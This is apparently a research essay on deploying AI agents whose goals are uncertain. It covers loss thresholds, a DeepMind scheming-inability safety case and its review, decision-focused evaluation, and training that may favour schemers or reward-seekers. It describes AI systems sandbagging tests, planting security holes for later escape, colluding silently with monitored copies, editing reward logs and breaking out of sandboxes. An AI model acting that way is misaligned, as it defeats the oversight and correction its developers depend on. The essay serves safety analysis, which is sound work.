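The company currently puts power-seeking at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. To get the odds down to 1 to 190, it needs evidence about 3.9 times as likely under the intended goal as under power-seeking. One clean run of the password test is 9 times as likely under the intended goal, so one run would be enough. If H were a million, the company would need a factor of about 4,100, which would take four clean runs.

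That calculation treats the runs as independent. If there is a 5% chance that a power-seeking agent would recognise every trap of this kind, clean runs can be at most 20 times as likely under the intended goal as under power-seeking, no matter how many there are. The odds of power-seeking can then fall no lower than 1 to 980, which justifies deploying the agent only if H is below about 4,950. A test can therefore be good enough for a decision with moderate stakes but not for one with very high stakes, however often the company repeats it.

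### Reducing the harm instead of the uncertainty

A system's affordances are what its tools, permissions, access and running time allow it to do once deployed. The company might cut off the coding agent's internet connection, limit it to one project at a time, and give it passwords that expire after each task. If these measures reduce H from 1000 to 100, the first threshold rises from 0.52% to 9.1%. The company's 2% estimate, previously too high for deployment, is now low enough, although the company has learned nothing new about the agent's goal.

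Narrower access usually makes a system less useful. If narrow access meant a loss of 2 for an agent with the intended goal, it would be the best choice for q between about 0.22% and 5.7%. The company would deploy with full access if q were lower and restrict the agent further if q were higher. If narrow access instead meant a loss of 5, as the existing restrictions do, it would have no advantage over them, because they limit the damage from a power-seeking agent to 50.

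In the limit case, the last row of the table, H is below 30 and deploying is the best option whether the agent seeks power or has the intended goal. The two goals are then verdict-equivalent, so evidence about which one the agent has is of no value for this decision. The same holds for all four original goals if deploying a score-seeking agent also leads to a loss below 8, the loss from restricting it. This kind of argument can even cover goals that the company has not thought of, if the agent's abilities limit the harm it can do. Evidence about goals can't easily do that, because such evidence only helps to choose among the hypotheses on the list.

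### Goals that are good enough for the situation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar approach in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. He argues that a system's goals only need to produce good results given the options and limits it will actually have, not however powerful it might become. Even a schemer waiting for a chance to escape can meet this standard if its developer denies it that chance, and the developer can continue to benefit from its work.

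In the company's loss table, the loss from deploying a power-seeking agent is therefore the loss from this deployment, with these permissions, not the worst thing an agent with that goal could ever do.

In a later essay, Carlsmith extends the argument to systems with motives unlike any human's. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but many are still reliable enough to use. A system with strange reasons for refusing to seize power could likewise be reliable enough, as long as it refuses on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. If he is right, a developer doesn't need to distinguish between two strange motives that both lead to refusal on those inputs.

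Carlsmith makes this conditional on monitoring and security remaining strong relative to the systems they guard, even as those systems improve. He is mainly concerned with systems of roughly human ability, during a possibly brief period when they could do valuable safety research but could not yet escape human control.

### When the limits do not last

Carlsmith's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that strange drives that look acceptable in today's systems would lead to catastrophe in much more powerful ones. Carlsmith accepts that even slightly flawed goals would be disastrous in an extremely powerful system that pursued long-term aims, but he argues that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. He concedes that a system with some long-term aims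 might still find a harmful strategy that its scruples happen not to rule out, and that relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". His argument therefore gives a developer a reason to group goals coarsely for one system in one setting, but not to keep the same grouping for a much more capable successor.

Limits on access can also fail while the system stays the same. Suppose that narrow access keeps the loss from a power-seeking agent at 100 when the limits hold, and that the loss is 1000 when they fail, which happens with probability f. Then

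H = 100 + 900f

With q at 2%, the company should deploy the agent only if f is below about 22%. The company has to estimate f for an agent looking for a way around the limits, and such an agent may get past them far more often than an ordinary one.

AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers quickly tightened their limits on agents but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. In Anthropic's four incidents, a configuration error had already undone the models' isolation, so the models did not have to defeat it. A company could make f quite small against a determined agent and still be exposed to its own mistakes.

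A system may use the access it has now to widen its options later. Carlsmith calls this early undermining. A schemer working for an AI developer could leave security holes in the code it writes, to use in a future escape, or produce deliberately flawed safety research. The loss from deploying it then includes damage that happens after the deployment ends.

A fitness-seeker that only wants reward for its current task has less reason to help an AI takeover than a system with longer-term goals. If no takeover will be feasible for at least six months and its tasks are shorter than that, it gains nothing from helping one. A developer could probably treat the two kinds of system as equivalent when the job is only designing web pages, but would need to distinguish them when the job is maintaining the software that monitors other AI systems.

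### A safety case that does not depend on goals

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented one for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it was misaligned, so their argument required little knowledge of its goals.

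Their argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Situational awareness here means that a model knows relevant facts about itself and its deployment, and can find and use them. Stealth is the ability to act against the developer's wishes without overseers noticing. DeepMind set the standard for stealth by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to do either.

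If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and nobody has to determine the model's goals. However, the conclusion covers only severe harm. In the company's terms, it sets an upper limit on H without reducing H to zero, so whether it justifies deployment depends on how high that limit is.

DeepMind supported the second premise with 16 tests, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Five of the tests concerned stealth. One required the model to find an opportunity for subversion, take it, and remove the traces. Another required it to express forbidden content in a way that a monitoring system would miss. The reviewers consider these two tests the most informative, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both.

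A third stealth test required long-term strategic rule-breaking. The reviewers give it less weight because a model could fail it through poor planning. They think the other two tests count slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

The other 11 tests concerned situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not complete its task without changing a configuration file. The last two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Models did not reliably pass these tests, but the reviewers count the 11 as only about three distinct tests.

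Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks the abilities these tests measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

### What the external review found

The six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but could not tell which decision it was meant to support. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, but the case might have been only a research exercise. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* suggests that it was, because it described the relevant capability levels as exploratory and gave no criteria for accepting risk at those levels. If the case was a research exercise, some of the reviewers' complaints about missing engineering documents are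 weaker. If it supported a deployment, a reader needs to know which one, since a 1% chance that the argument is wrong could be acceptable for one use and far too high for another.

DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" in the case. In a separate paper, it described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers used their own definition, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. There are more detailed scales, such as the one in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which distinguishes events that cause some harm or inconvenience, events that do great damage but can still be contained, and events that are maximally severe and permanent. Changing H by a factor of ten can change the deployment decision (see the table of thresholds), so leaving its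 upper limit undefined is a serious omission.

The reviewers' objection about the system itself is the most relevant to tool access. DeepMind did not specify whether its claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and software around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers described a deployed system with 11 components, including permissions, monitors and human supervisors, and thought DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model at the centre.

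The system's other components can supply what the model lacks. A prompt might contain details of the company's network that the model could not have discovered, and stored notes might let it build knowledge over many sessions. The surrounding software could also chain actions that each look harmless to a monitor. A weak model with broad access might therefore cause harm that it could not cause in a test.

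Barrett and colleagues challenge the comparison with employees by pointing to two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In each case, one change to an important system got past the ordinary checks, even though no skilled concealment was involved.

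The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, at least by the reviewers' definition. Knight Capital's loss falls short of their $1 billion threshold, so it only illustrates how such harm can happen. DeepMind could respond that neither event significantly harmed humanity, or that its argument concerned deliberate scheming and not accidents. The second response would not help much, because a schemer with the same access could introduce the same fault once and let it pass for a mistake, which takes far less stealth than a long secret campaign.

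Some of the reviewers' other scenarios do not require a misaligned goal. In one, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that someone has mistakenly given a privileged account and an open internet connection. The agent needs skill at hacking and long-term planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but are not required. Anthropic's incidents involved a similar error, so the scenario is hard to dismiss.

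The argument that a model is safe because it is incapable may still depend on the model's goals. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would look incapable. Carlsmith argues that a system that wants only reward for its current task will generally show its full ability if the test rewards doing so, whereas a schemer might hold back. A developer that can't rule out sandbagging therefore has to consider the model's goals before trusting the evidence of inability. A model with very little situational awareness probably couldn't sandbag, but low situational awareness is part of what the tests were supposed to establish.

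DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. The reviewers understood from the clarification that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In its own paper, DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including that AI agents can act faster than people, that companies might oversee them less closely to save money, and that its human comparison scores came from very few people.

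### How long an inability case stays valid

An argument that a system is unable to cause harm stops holding once the system gains the ability. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors to the model within four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that it did not tie this period to anything measurable. They also point out that developers are trying to build many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity that customers want. The reviewers recommend that a developer state in advance which results, new tools or wider uses would invalidate the case, a question that applies to any judgment about a system that later changes.

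Models released since then give reason to doubt that the situational-awareness premise would still hold. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios and sometimes recognised that they were in a test. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural evaluation. It did so more often in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown. Recognising a test is one part of situational awareness, though it does not show that a model could exploit a deployment.

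Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, takes a more cautious approach. It sets a capability level for situational awareness and stealth, and the stealth part requires only the ability to get around basic oversight, a much lower bar than top human-level skill. Google accepts the misalignment risk from a model below its capability levels without asking about the model's goals. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk and may take the model's propensities into account. It lists limits on affordances among the possible safeguards, and it may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. A developer that can no longer rely on the inability argument therefore needs effective limits on what the model can do, good evidence about what it pursues, or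 some of each.

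## Where should evaluation effort go once the decision is known?

A company that still needs evidence about its agent's goal has limited time to collect it. An error in its estimates does harm only if it leads the company to choose a worse option. The company should therefore focus its tests where errors are likely to lead it to a much worse option, which may not be where it knows least.

### What an estimation error costs

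Suppose again that only the intended goal and power-seeking remain possible. The company should then deploy the agent if the probability of power-seeking is below about 0.52%, restrict it if the probability is between that and 33%, and retrain it if the probability is higher. The company may misjudge this probability. Let q be the probability it would reach by using its evidence correctly, and q̂ the estimate it acts on.

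| Estimate q̂ | Correct q | Option chosen | Best option | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | Restrict | Restrict | 0 |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | Restrict | Deploy | 5.18 − 4 = 1.18 |
| 0.4% | 2% | Deploy | Restrict | 20 − 5.9 = 14.1 |

An error of 25 percentage points causes no regret here, while an error of 1.6 points causes a regret of 14.1. The direction of the error also matters. Overestimating q causes a regret of at most 15, from retraining an agent that certainly has the intended goal, but underestimating it can cause a regret of up to 970, from deploying an agent that is certainly power-seeking. Nearly all of this danger comes from estimates low enough to favour deployment, because restricting an agent that the company should have retrained causes a regret of at most 20. A company about to deploy should therefore spend most of its remaining effort looking for reasons its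 estimate might be too low.

### Training a predictor on its decisions

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems, call the last column of the table the decision loss. Decision-focused learning means training or choosing a predictor by how good its resulting decisions are instead of by its average error.

The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mo Liu, 2026) gives an example of a driver choosing between two routes. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number x. A straight line fitted to past costs by least squares, the standard method, follows the data closely, but a driver who used it would switch routes at x = 4 instead of the correct point, about x = 1. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses a cost of 1 in the right place, so a driver who used it would make nearly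 optimal choices.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the decision loss for a list of predicted costs ĉ and a list of true costs c. If w*(ĉ) is the option that would be best if the prediction were right, then

decision loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

The SPO loss, named after the paper "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'", is the true cost of the option chosen using the prediction minus the true cost of the best option. For the company, the cost vector c contains the expected losses from deploying, restricting and retraining.

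Most training algorithms improve a predictor in small steps by following the slope of its loss, but the decision loss is flat except where it jumps. If q is 2%, the decision loss is 14.1 for estimates below 0.52%, zero from there to 33%, and 9.4 above 33%. Raising an estimate from 0.3% to 0.4% brings it closer to the truth but leaves the loss at 14.1, so the loss gives the algorithm no information about which direction to move.

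Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+. For a menu of separate options, where b is the option that is truly best, it is

SPO+ = maxₐ (cₐ − 2ĉₐ) + 2ĉ_b − c_b

SPO+ is never smaller than the decision loss, and it is convex, so an algorithm that reduces it step by step cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. When q is 2%, SPO+ is 16.5 for an estimate of 0.4% and 12.6 for an estimate of 0.6%, even though the second estimate already leads to the right option. It falls to zero at an estimate of about 1.3%, stays there until about 17.7%, and then rises. Training on SPO+ therefore pushes estimates some distance away from the thresholds, which leaves a margin for error.

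Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises the average decision loss, given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the predictor. They also assume that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, and that a single option is best for the average costs. The company's losses are far from symmetric, since most agents do no damage and a few do a great deal.

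This can make SPO+ fail badly. Suppose the company trains a predictor on the records of many past agents, 98% with the intended goal and 2% power-seeking, which all looked the same before deployment. With the losses in the running example, the predictions that minimise average SPO+ make deploying look best, even though its expected loss is 20, compared with 5.9 for restricting. This happens because slightly raising the predicted loss from deployment increases SPO+ for 98 of every 100 agents and decreases it by the same amount each for the other two, however much damage those two would do. Least squares would predict the average losses correctly, so the company would restrict the agent.

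### When ordinary prediction does as well

Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, compared the two kinds of training on several planning problems. They measured regret from 0 for perfect decisions to 1 for a worst-case benchmark. For dividing an advertising budget between websites, average regret was 0.425 with ordinary training and 0.163 with decision-focused training, though the results varied widely over the ten runs. For choosing a portfolio of shares, the two were almost equal, at 0.515 and 0.517. Jeon and colleagues explain that accurate predictions are more directly related to good decisions in the portfolio problem. They got the lowest regret in most of their tests by combining the two kinds of training.

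In a survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) describe a theoretical result that, given enough data, ordinary prediction does better than decision-focused training if the model can represent the true relationship, and worse if it cannot. Elmachtoub and Grigas found a similar pattern in simulated route planning. Least squares did as well as SPO+ when costs were close to a linear function of the inputs, but SPO+ generally did better as the relationship became more curved.

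Nobody has a well-specified model of how AI systems acquire their goals, so this result gives a developer some reason to judge its models by their decisions. Because SPO+ fails on lopsided losses, the developer also has reason to use the decision loss itself whenever the menu of options is short enough to calculate it.

### Choosing the next evaluation

The same idea can guide which data to collect. In Mo Liu's route example, x ranges from 0 to 8, but the driver should concentrate on values between 0 and 2. Observations above 4 mostly improve the cost predictions where the right route is already clear.

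Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, turn this into a procedure. It starts with a finite list of candidate predictors and a set of possible experiments, then repeats three steps:

1. For each experiment, measure how much the remaining candidates disagree about it.
2. Pick an experiment at random, with a higher chance for those that cause more disagreement.
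3. Observe the result, and drop any candidate whose decision loss so far is clearly worse than the best candidate's.

An ordinary design measures disagreement by how far apart the predictions are. Wan and colleagues compare only the proportions between the predicted costs, which they call the prediction's direction. Doubling every predicted cost leaves the best option unchanged, so a disagreement about scale alone cannot affect the decision.

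The company could use such a procedure to decide which kind of agent to investigate next. Suppose it has two rival accounts of how power-seeking arises in training. Depending on the account, the probability of power-seeking is 5% or 30% for its web-design agents and 0.4% or 2% for its server-administration agents. The losses are the same for both kinds of agent. The company would restrict the web-design agents under either account, but for the server-administration agents, trusting the wrong account would add 14.1 to its losses if the true figure is 2% and 1.18 if it is 0.4%. It should therefore study the server-administration agents first, whereas an ordinary design would favour the web-design agents because the accounts differ by 25 points there.

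Wan and colleagues use direction as a stand-in for the decision loss, because calculating the loss itself would mean solving a large planning problem for every prediction. This stand-in can mislead. If the accounts gave 0.4% and 0.6% for the server-administration agents, their directions would differ by 0.11, compared with 0.25 for the web-design agents, so the procedure would favour the web-design agents, for which the disagreement doesn't matter. A company with three options can avoid this problem by calculating the decision loss directly.

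Wan and colleagues tested their procedure on more than 60,000 patient records from a heart-disease dataset. The candidates were five predictors, one trained on far more data than the rest. At each step the procedure chose one of 15 types of patient and received a true diagnosis for that type. The results below show the percentage by which the decision loss exceeded that of the best candidate, averaged over 100 trials.

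| Basis for choosing patients | Basis for dropping candidates | Missed case and false alarm equally costly | Missed case 15 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Decision loss | 2.47% | 0.00% |
| Size of gap | Decision loss | 2.56% | 2.70% |
| Direction | Squared error | 3.20% | 22.02% |
| Size of gap | Squared error | 3.13% | 22.49% |

The ordinary method in the bottom row did about as well as the others with equal costs, but much worse with lopsided costs. Judging the candidates by their decisions reduced the excess from 22.49% to 2.70%, and choosing patients by direction removed the rest. This suggests that a developer could gain more by changing how it scores its existing evidence than by changing which tests it runs, although one medical dataset is weak evidence for that.

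None of these papers applies the method to an AI system's goals. Wan and colleagues tested it on heart disease and on assigning writing tasks to language models, where the unknown was how well each model would do the task. Mo Liu comes a little closer, suggesting that developers who pay people to rate AI outputs should prioritise prompts for which plausible models imply different actions. Villin and colleagues choose tests that reveal an agent's reward function, but they don't consider whether a decision depends on what the tests reveal.

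### What changes when the unknown is a goal

The heart-disease procedure had access to the true diagnosis after each choice, and Elmachtoub and Grigas train on past cases with known costs, but nobody can look up an AI system's true goal. A developer could train systems to have known goals and use those as examples, but a predictor that recognises planted goals may miss goals that arise by accident. A year of deployment without incident doesn't reveal the system's goal either, because a power-seeking agent may be waiting for a better opportunity.

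For now, a company cannot train a goal predictor this way with any confidence. It can still use the decision loss to rank its disagreements, because that calculation needs only a loss table and the rival estimates.

People can dispute the loss table, and changing it can reverse the ranking. If deploying a power-seeking agent led to a loss of 100 instead of 1000, the threshold for deployment would rise to 9.1%. The company would then deploy the server-administration agents under either account, so it would lose nothing by trusting the wrong one. For the web-design agents, trusting the wrong account would now lose it 2.25 if the true figure is 5% and 11.5 if it is 30%. Two managers who disagreed about the possible damage would therefore send the evaluators to different agents. The company could calculate the ranking under each manager's table and start with any disagreement between accounts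 that matters under both tables. If there is none, as here, it may learn more by investigating how much damage an agent could do.

Thresholds also change as a system gains tools or its safeguards improve. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) developed methods for decisions whose losses change from one round to the next, and proved limits on how much worse these methods perform than the best available predictors. However, the methods require the true losses to be revealed at the end of every round, and a company that deploys an agent may not know the consequences of its decision for a long time.

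Rare and severe cases are a further difficulty because most decision-focused methods minimise average regret over their training examples. If 0.4% of agents are power-seeking, a sample of 100 agents will contain none about two times in three. No method can learn from cases missing from its data.

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a predictor to minimise average regret over the worst cases only, a measure known as the conditional value at risk. If the company applied that standard to the worst 5% of cases, its threshold for deployment would fall from 0.52% to about 0.026%. Mistaking 0.4% for 0.6% would then add no regret, because the company would restrict the agent either way. But expected loss already counts the full 1000 for a power-seeking agent, so the company would need a separate reason to be this cautious, such as distrust of its own probabilities.

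Concentrating on a threshold can also make a developer miss goals that nobody listed. Wan and colleagues' procedure never runs an experiment on which all the remaining candidates agree, and it never brings back a candidate it has dropped. If the customer-service agents are safe according to both of the company's accounts, the procedure will not test those agents, even if both accounts are wrong. When every candidate is wrong, the procedure still returns the one whose decisions looked best.

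A simple remedy is to give every kind of test some minimum chance of selection and to reserve part of the budget for searches that do not start from a list of goals. Anthropic's search of its transcripts after the cybersecurity incidents, for example, was broad and did not aim at any threshold. How much to reserve depends on how likely the true goal is to be missing from the list, and evaluators cannot get that probability from the decision loss.

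## Can unintended goals that look harmless be ignored?

A developer can ignore an unintended goal if taking it into account would not change what the developer does. Every trained system probably has some unintended goals, and developers can ignore many of them. Others look harmless only because the system still has little skill or access, or because its behavior fits both a harmless goal and a worse one.

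### The case for ignoring them

Training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score, even if it did nothing to earn that score. Suppose a coding agent makes jokes in half its attempts, and those attempts happen to score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.5. If each round of training changes the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its score, jokes will appear in 54.5% of attempts after one round and about 86% after ten. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the first figure directly:

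change in average trait = (covariance of trait and score ÷ average score) + transmission

Transmission, which is any change in the trait itself from one round to the next, is zero here. The share of attempts with jokes therefore rises by the covariance divided by the average score, which is 0.025 / 0.55, or 4.5 percentage points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to features of a language model's internal activity during reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The direction in which training moved a feature was associated with whether it went with right or wrong answers at the start, though the size of the change varied between features. A developer that insisted on removing every trait acquired this way might never release a model.

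The company rarely needs to consider every unintended goal. The style quirk doesn't change the decision, and even a goal that calls for a different decision can be too unlikely to matter. Suppose the company has ruled out power-seeking. Deploying a score-seeking agent instead of restricting it adds a loss of 12, while restricting a good agent instead of deploying it adds a loss of 5, so deploying is better as long as the probability of score-seeking is below 5/17, or about 29%. The current probability is about 8%, so the company would make the same choice if it left score-seeking off its list.

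Four conditions make a goal safer to ignore:

- Its scope is narrow, so it affects only a few kinds of task, and little depends on them.
- Its horizon is short, so the system gains nothing from a plan that takes months.
- It is cheap to satisfy, so the system has no need to get around the developer.
- It does not lead to worse behaviour as the system becomes more capable.

If deploying a more capable score-seeking agent caused damage of 200 instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 29% to about 2.5%, and the company could no longer ignore an 8% chance that its agent was score-seeking. A short horizon alone also doesn't make a goal safe to ignore. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed, models pursuing narrow tasks broke into real systems.

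### What training selects for

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris analyse which goals training is likely to produce. They describe a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern can be as narrow as closing every bracket or as broad as wanting a high reward. A pattern is more likely to steer the deployed system if it has high fitness, meaning that it causes behaviour that training reinforces, and if it was likely to arise to begin with. They compare this to Bayesian updating, with fitness as the evidence.

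Suppose the coding agent's training includes a faulty test that correct code fails. An agent that only wants to write good software loses reward on that task. Three other kinds of agent do not:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected, for its own sake, so it writes whatever passes the test.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only by having influence after training, such as long-term power, so it passes the test to protect that influence.
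- A kludge is a bundle of narrow habits, one of which is to write special code for faulty tests.

All three could earn perfect scores in training and then behave differently in deployment. The fitness-seeker would probably keep acting as though somebody might grade its work, which Mallen and Shlegeris consider relatively controllable. The schemer would try to gain long-term power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Many kludges would behave much as they did in training, although some combinations of habits could lead a system to seize power when it got the chance. The company therefore can't tell from a perfect training record alone whether to deploy, restrict or retrain the system.

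Training rewards schemers, fitness-seekers and systems with narrow habits equally, so which one it produces depends on the prior, and the arguments about the prior conflict. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its long-term goal, and training may remove reasoning that never changes what the system does, leaving a fitness-seeker. Narrow habits take less computation than either, but they give a system no guidance on an unfamiliar task. The intended goal also has some advantages. Developers can describe it to the system at length, and many current models seem to finish training without ever trying the cheats that would have raised their scores.

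Whether a goal is acceptable can also depend on what the system can access. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that wants a high number in the log file where its developers record rewards. As long as passing tests is the only way to raise that number, the agent behaves like any other reward-seeker. Once it can edit the file, it has no reason to pass tests, so the same goal stops producing useful work.

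The model leaves out the order in which a system learns things. Penalties for a crude cheat early in training might stop a system from ever trying a subtler one. The model also mostly leaves out reflection, in which a system might revise its goals by thinking about them. It is a good reason to keep considering all three hypotheses, but it doesn't show how probable each one is.

### Three kinds of fitness-seeker

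Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, argues that reward-seeking is only one of several kinds of fitness-seeking and that they carry different risks. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, such as all the steps in one programming task. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants that shared reward to be high. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

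return at step t = r(t) + γ × r(t + 1) + γ² × r(t + 2) + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, so the two kinds of system behave identically. They can behave differently if developers reward steps separately. An influence-seeker's goal is to be the system that does the work in deployment, and it will give up reward to achieve that.

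| Kind of system | Would developers notice? | How far ahead it looks | Risk of seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Probably, at first | The return on one action | Lowest, since one action is rarely enough |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Probably, at first | The end of the episode | Low for short episodes, higher if a whole deployment counts as one |
| Influence-seeker | Less likely | The end of the deployment | High once it is confident of success |
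| Schemer | Less likely | Years or more | High once it is confident of success |

Developers might detect a reward-seeker using what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They give the system real control over its reward in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it that they have done so. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows this will probably stop its release. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it would rather be released. The test works only if the system believes the developers, and a system trained in artificial situations has reason to doubt them.

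The difference between a reward-seeker and an influence-seeker matters if the company plans to have one copy of its agent monitor another. A copy that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other's bad behaviour, so it would probably report it, at least while developers could recognise that behaviour themselves. An influence-seeker might keep quiet, because a report could lead the company to withdraw both copies.

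Real systems are unlikely to fit into just one row. An agent that mostly wants reward but also slightly wants long-term power would still take the offer in an honest test, so it would look like an ordinary reward-seeker. But it might also leave a flaw in some safety software if it were unlikely to be caught, because it would lose almost no reward by doing so. Identifying an agent's main goal is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless.

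### Training away the visible problem

A company that catches its agent seeking reward will probably train it to stop. Redwood Research warns that this training could replace the reward-seeker with something harder to find, such as a reward-seeker that distrusts honest tests, an influence-seeker or a schemer. Each would pass the test that exposed the original reward-seeker.

As an invented example, suppose each round of training turns 80% of visible reward-seekers into agents with the intended goal, leaves 15% unchanged, and turns 5% into influence-seekers that hide. If the company repeats the training until its agent passes every test, the chance that the agent is now an influence-seeker is 5/85, or about 5.9%. If an influence-seeker does as much damage as a power-seeking agent, the expected losses are 58.8 for deploying the agent and 7.6 for restricting it. Restricting the original score-seeking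 agent had a loss of 8, so the company has gained almost nothing from the training.

A developer could avoid this by stopping to look for the cause when it finds misalignment. Redwood Research expects competition to make that difficult, since the developer must then release a visibly misaligned system, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind. Keeping some tests out of training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because other changes to training might make a system generally better at avoiding detection.

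This argument is mostly theoretical. Højmark and colleagues cite some preliminary support from earlier work, in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. This evidence falls far short of showing that reward-seekers turn into influence-seekers, but even a small probability that they do would change the company's decision.

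### Have models learned to please their graders?

In the o3 experiment described earlier, the model's beliefs about its grader affected how often it broke a promise, and the effect was much larger late in training. A model might respond to such beliefs for an innocent reason. For example, if it learns that graders like a code style, it may infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues saw this in preliminary trials, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style after reading that European law required it.

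They therefore always gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences. One copy of a model learned from about 9,200 invented documents that the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. The researchers did not state these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised a test and chosen whatever it thought the testers wanted. They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

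Across 14 coding evaluations, later training stages of o3 chose the grader's preferred style more often. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training. This is fairly strong evidence that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. It does not show how a released model would behave, because these stages had no safety training.

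A second result bears more directly on whether developers can ignore a narrow habit. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On matters that had nothing to do with cheating, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. A developer who dismissed the cheating as a habit confined to faulty tests could have missed this broader difference.

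*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training did not encourage reward-seeking, or perhaps the method does not detect it in every model. Either way, a developer would need to measure its own system before assuming that the o3 result applies.

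### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a narrow failure by training on a wider range of tasks, for example by placing the coin at random in CoinRun. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, has the side effect of favouring strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The paper introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models.

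Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts, split evenly among environments. A habit that earns reward in only one environment can be reinforced up to 100 times if there are 10 environments, but only twice if there are 500. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case.

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simple mathematical model to study the same question, reaches a similar conclusion. Reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. In the model, each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

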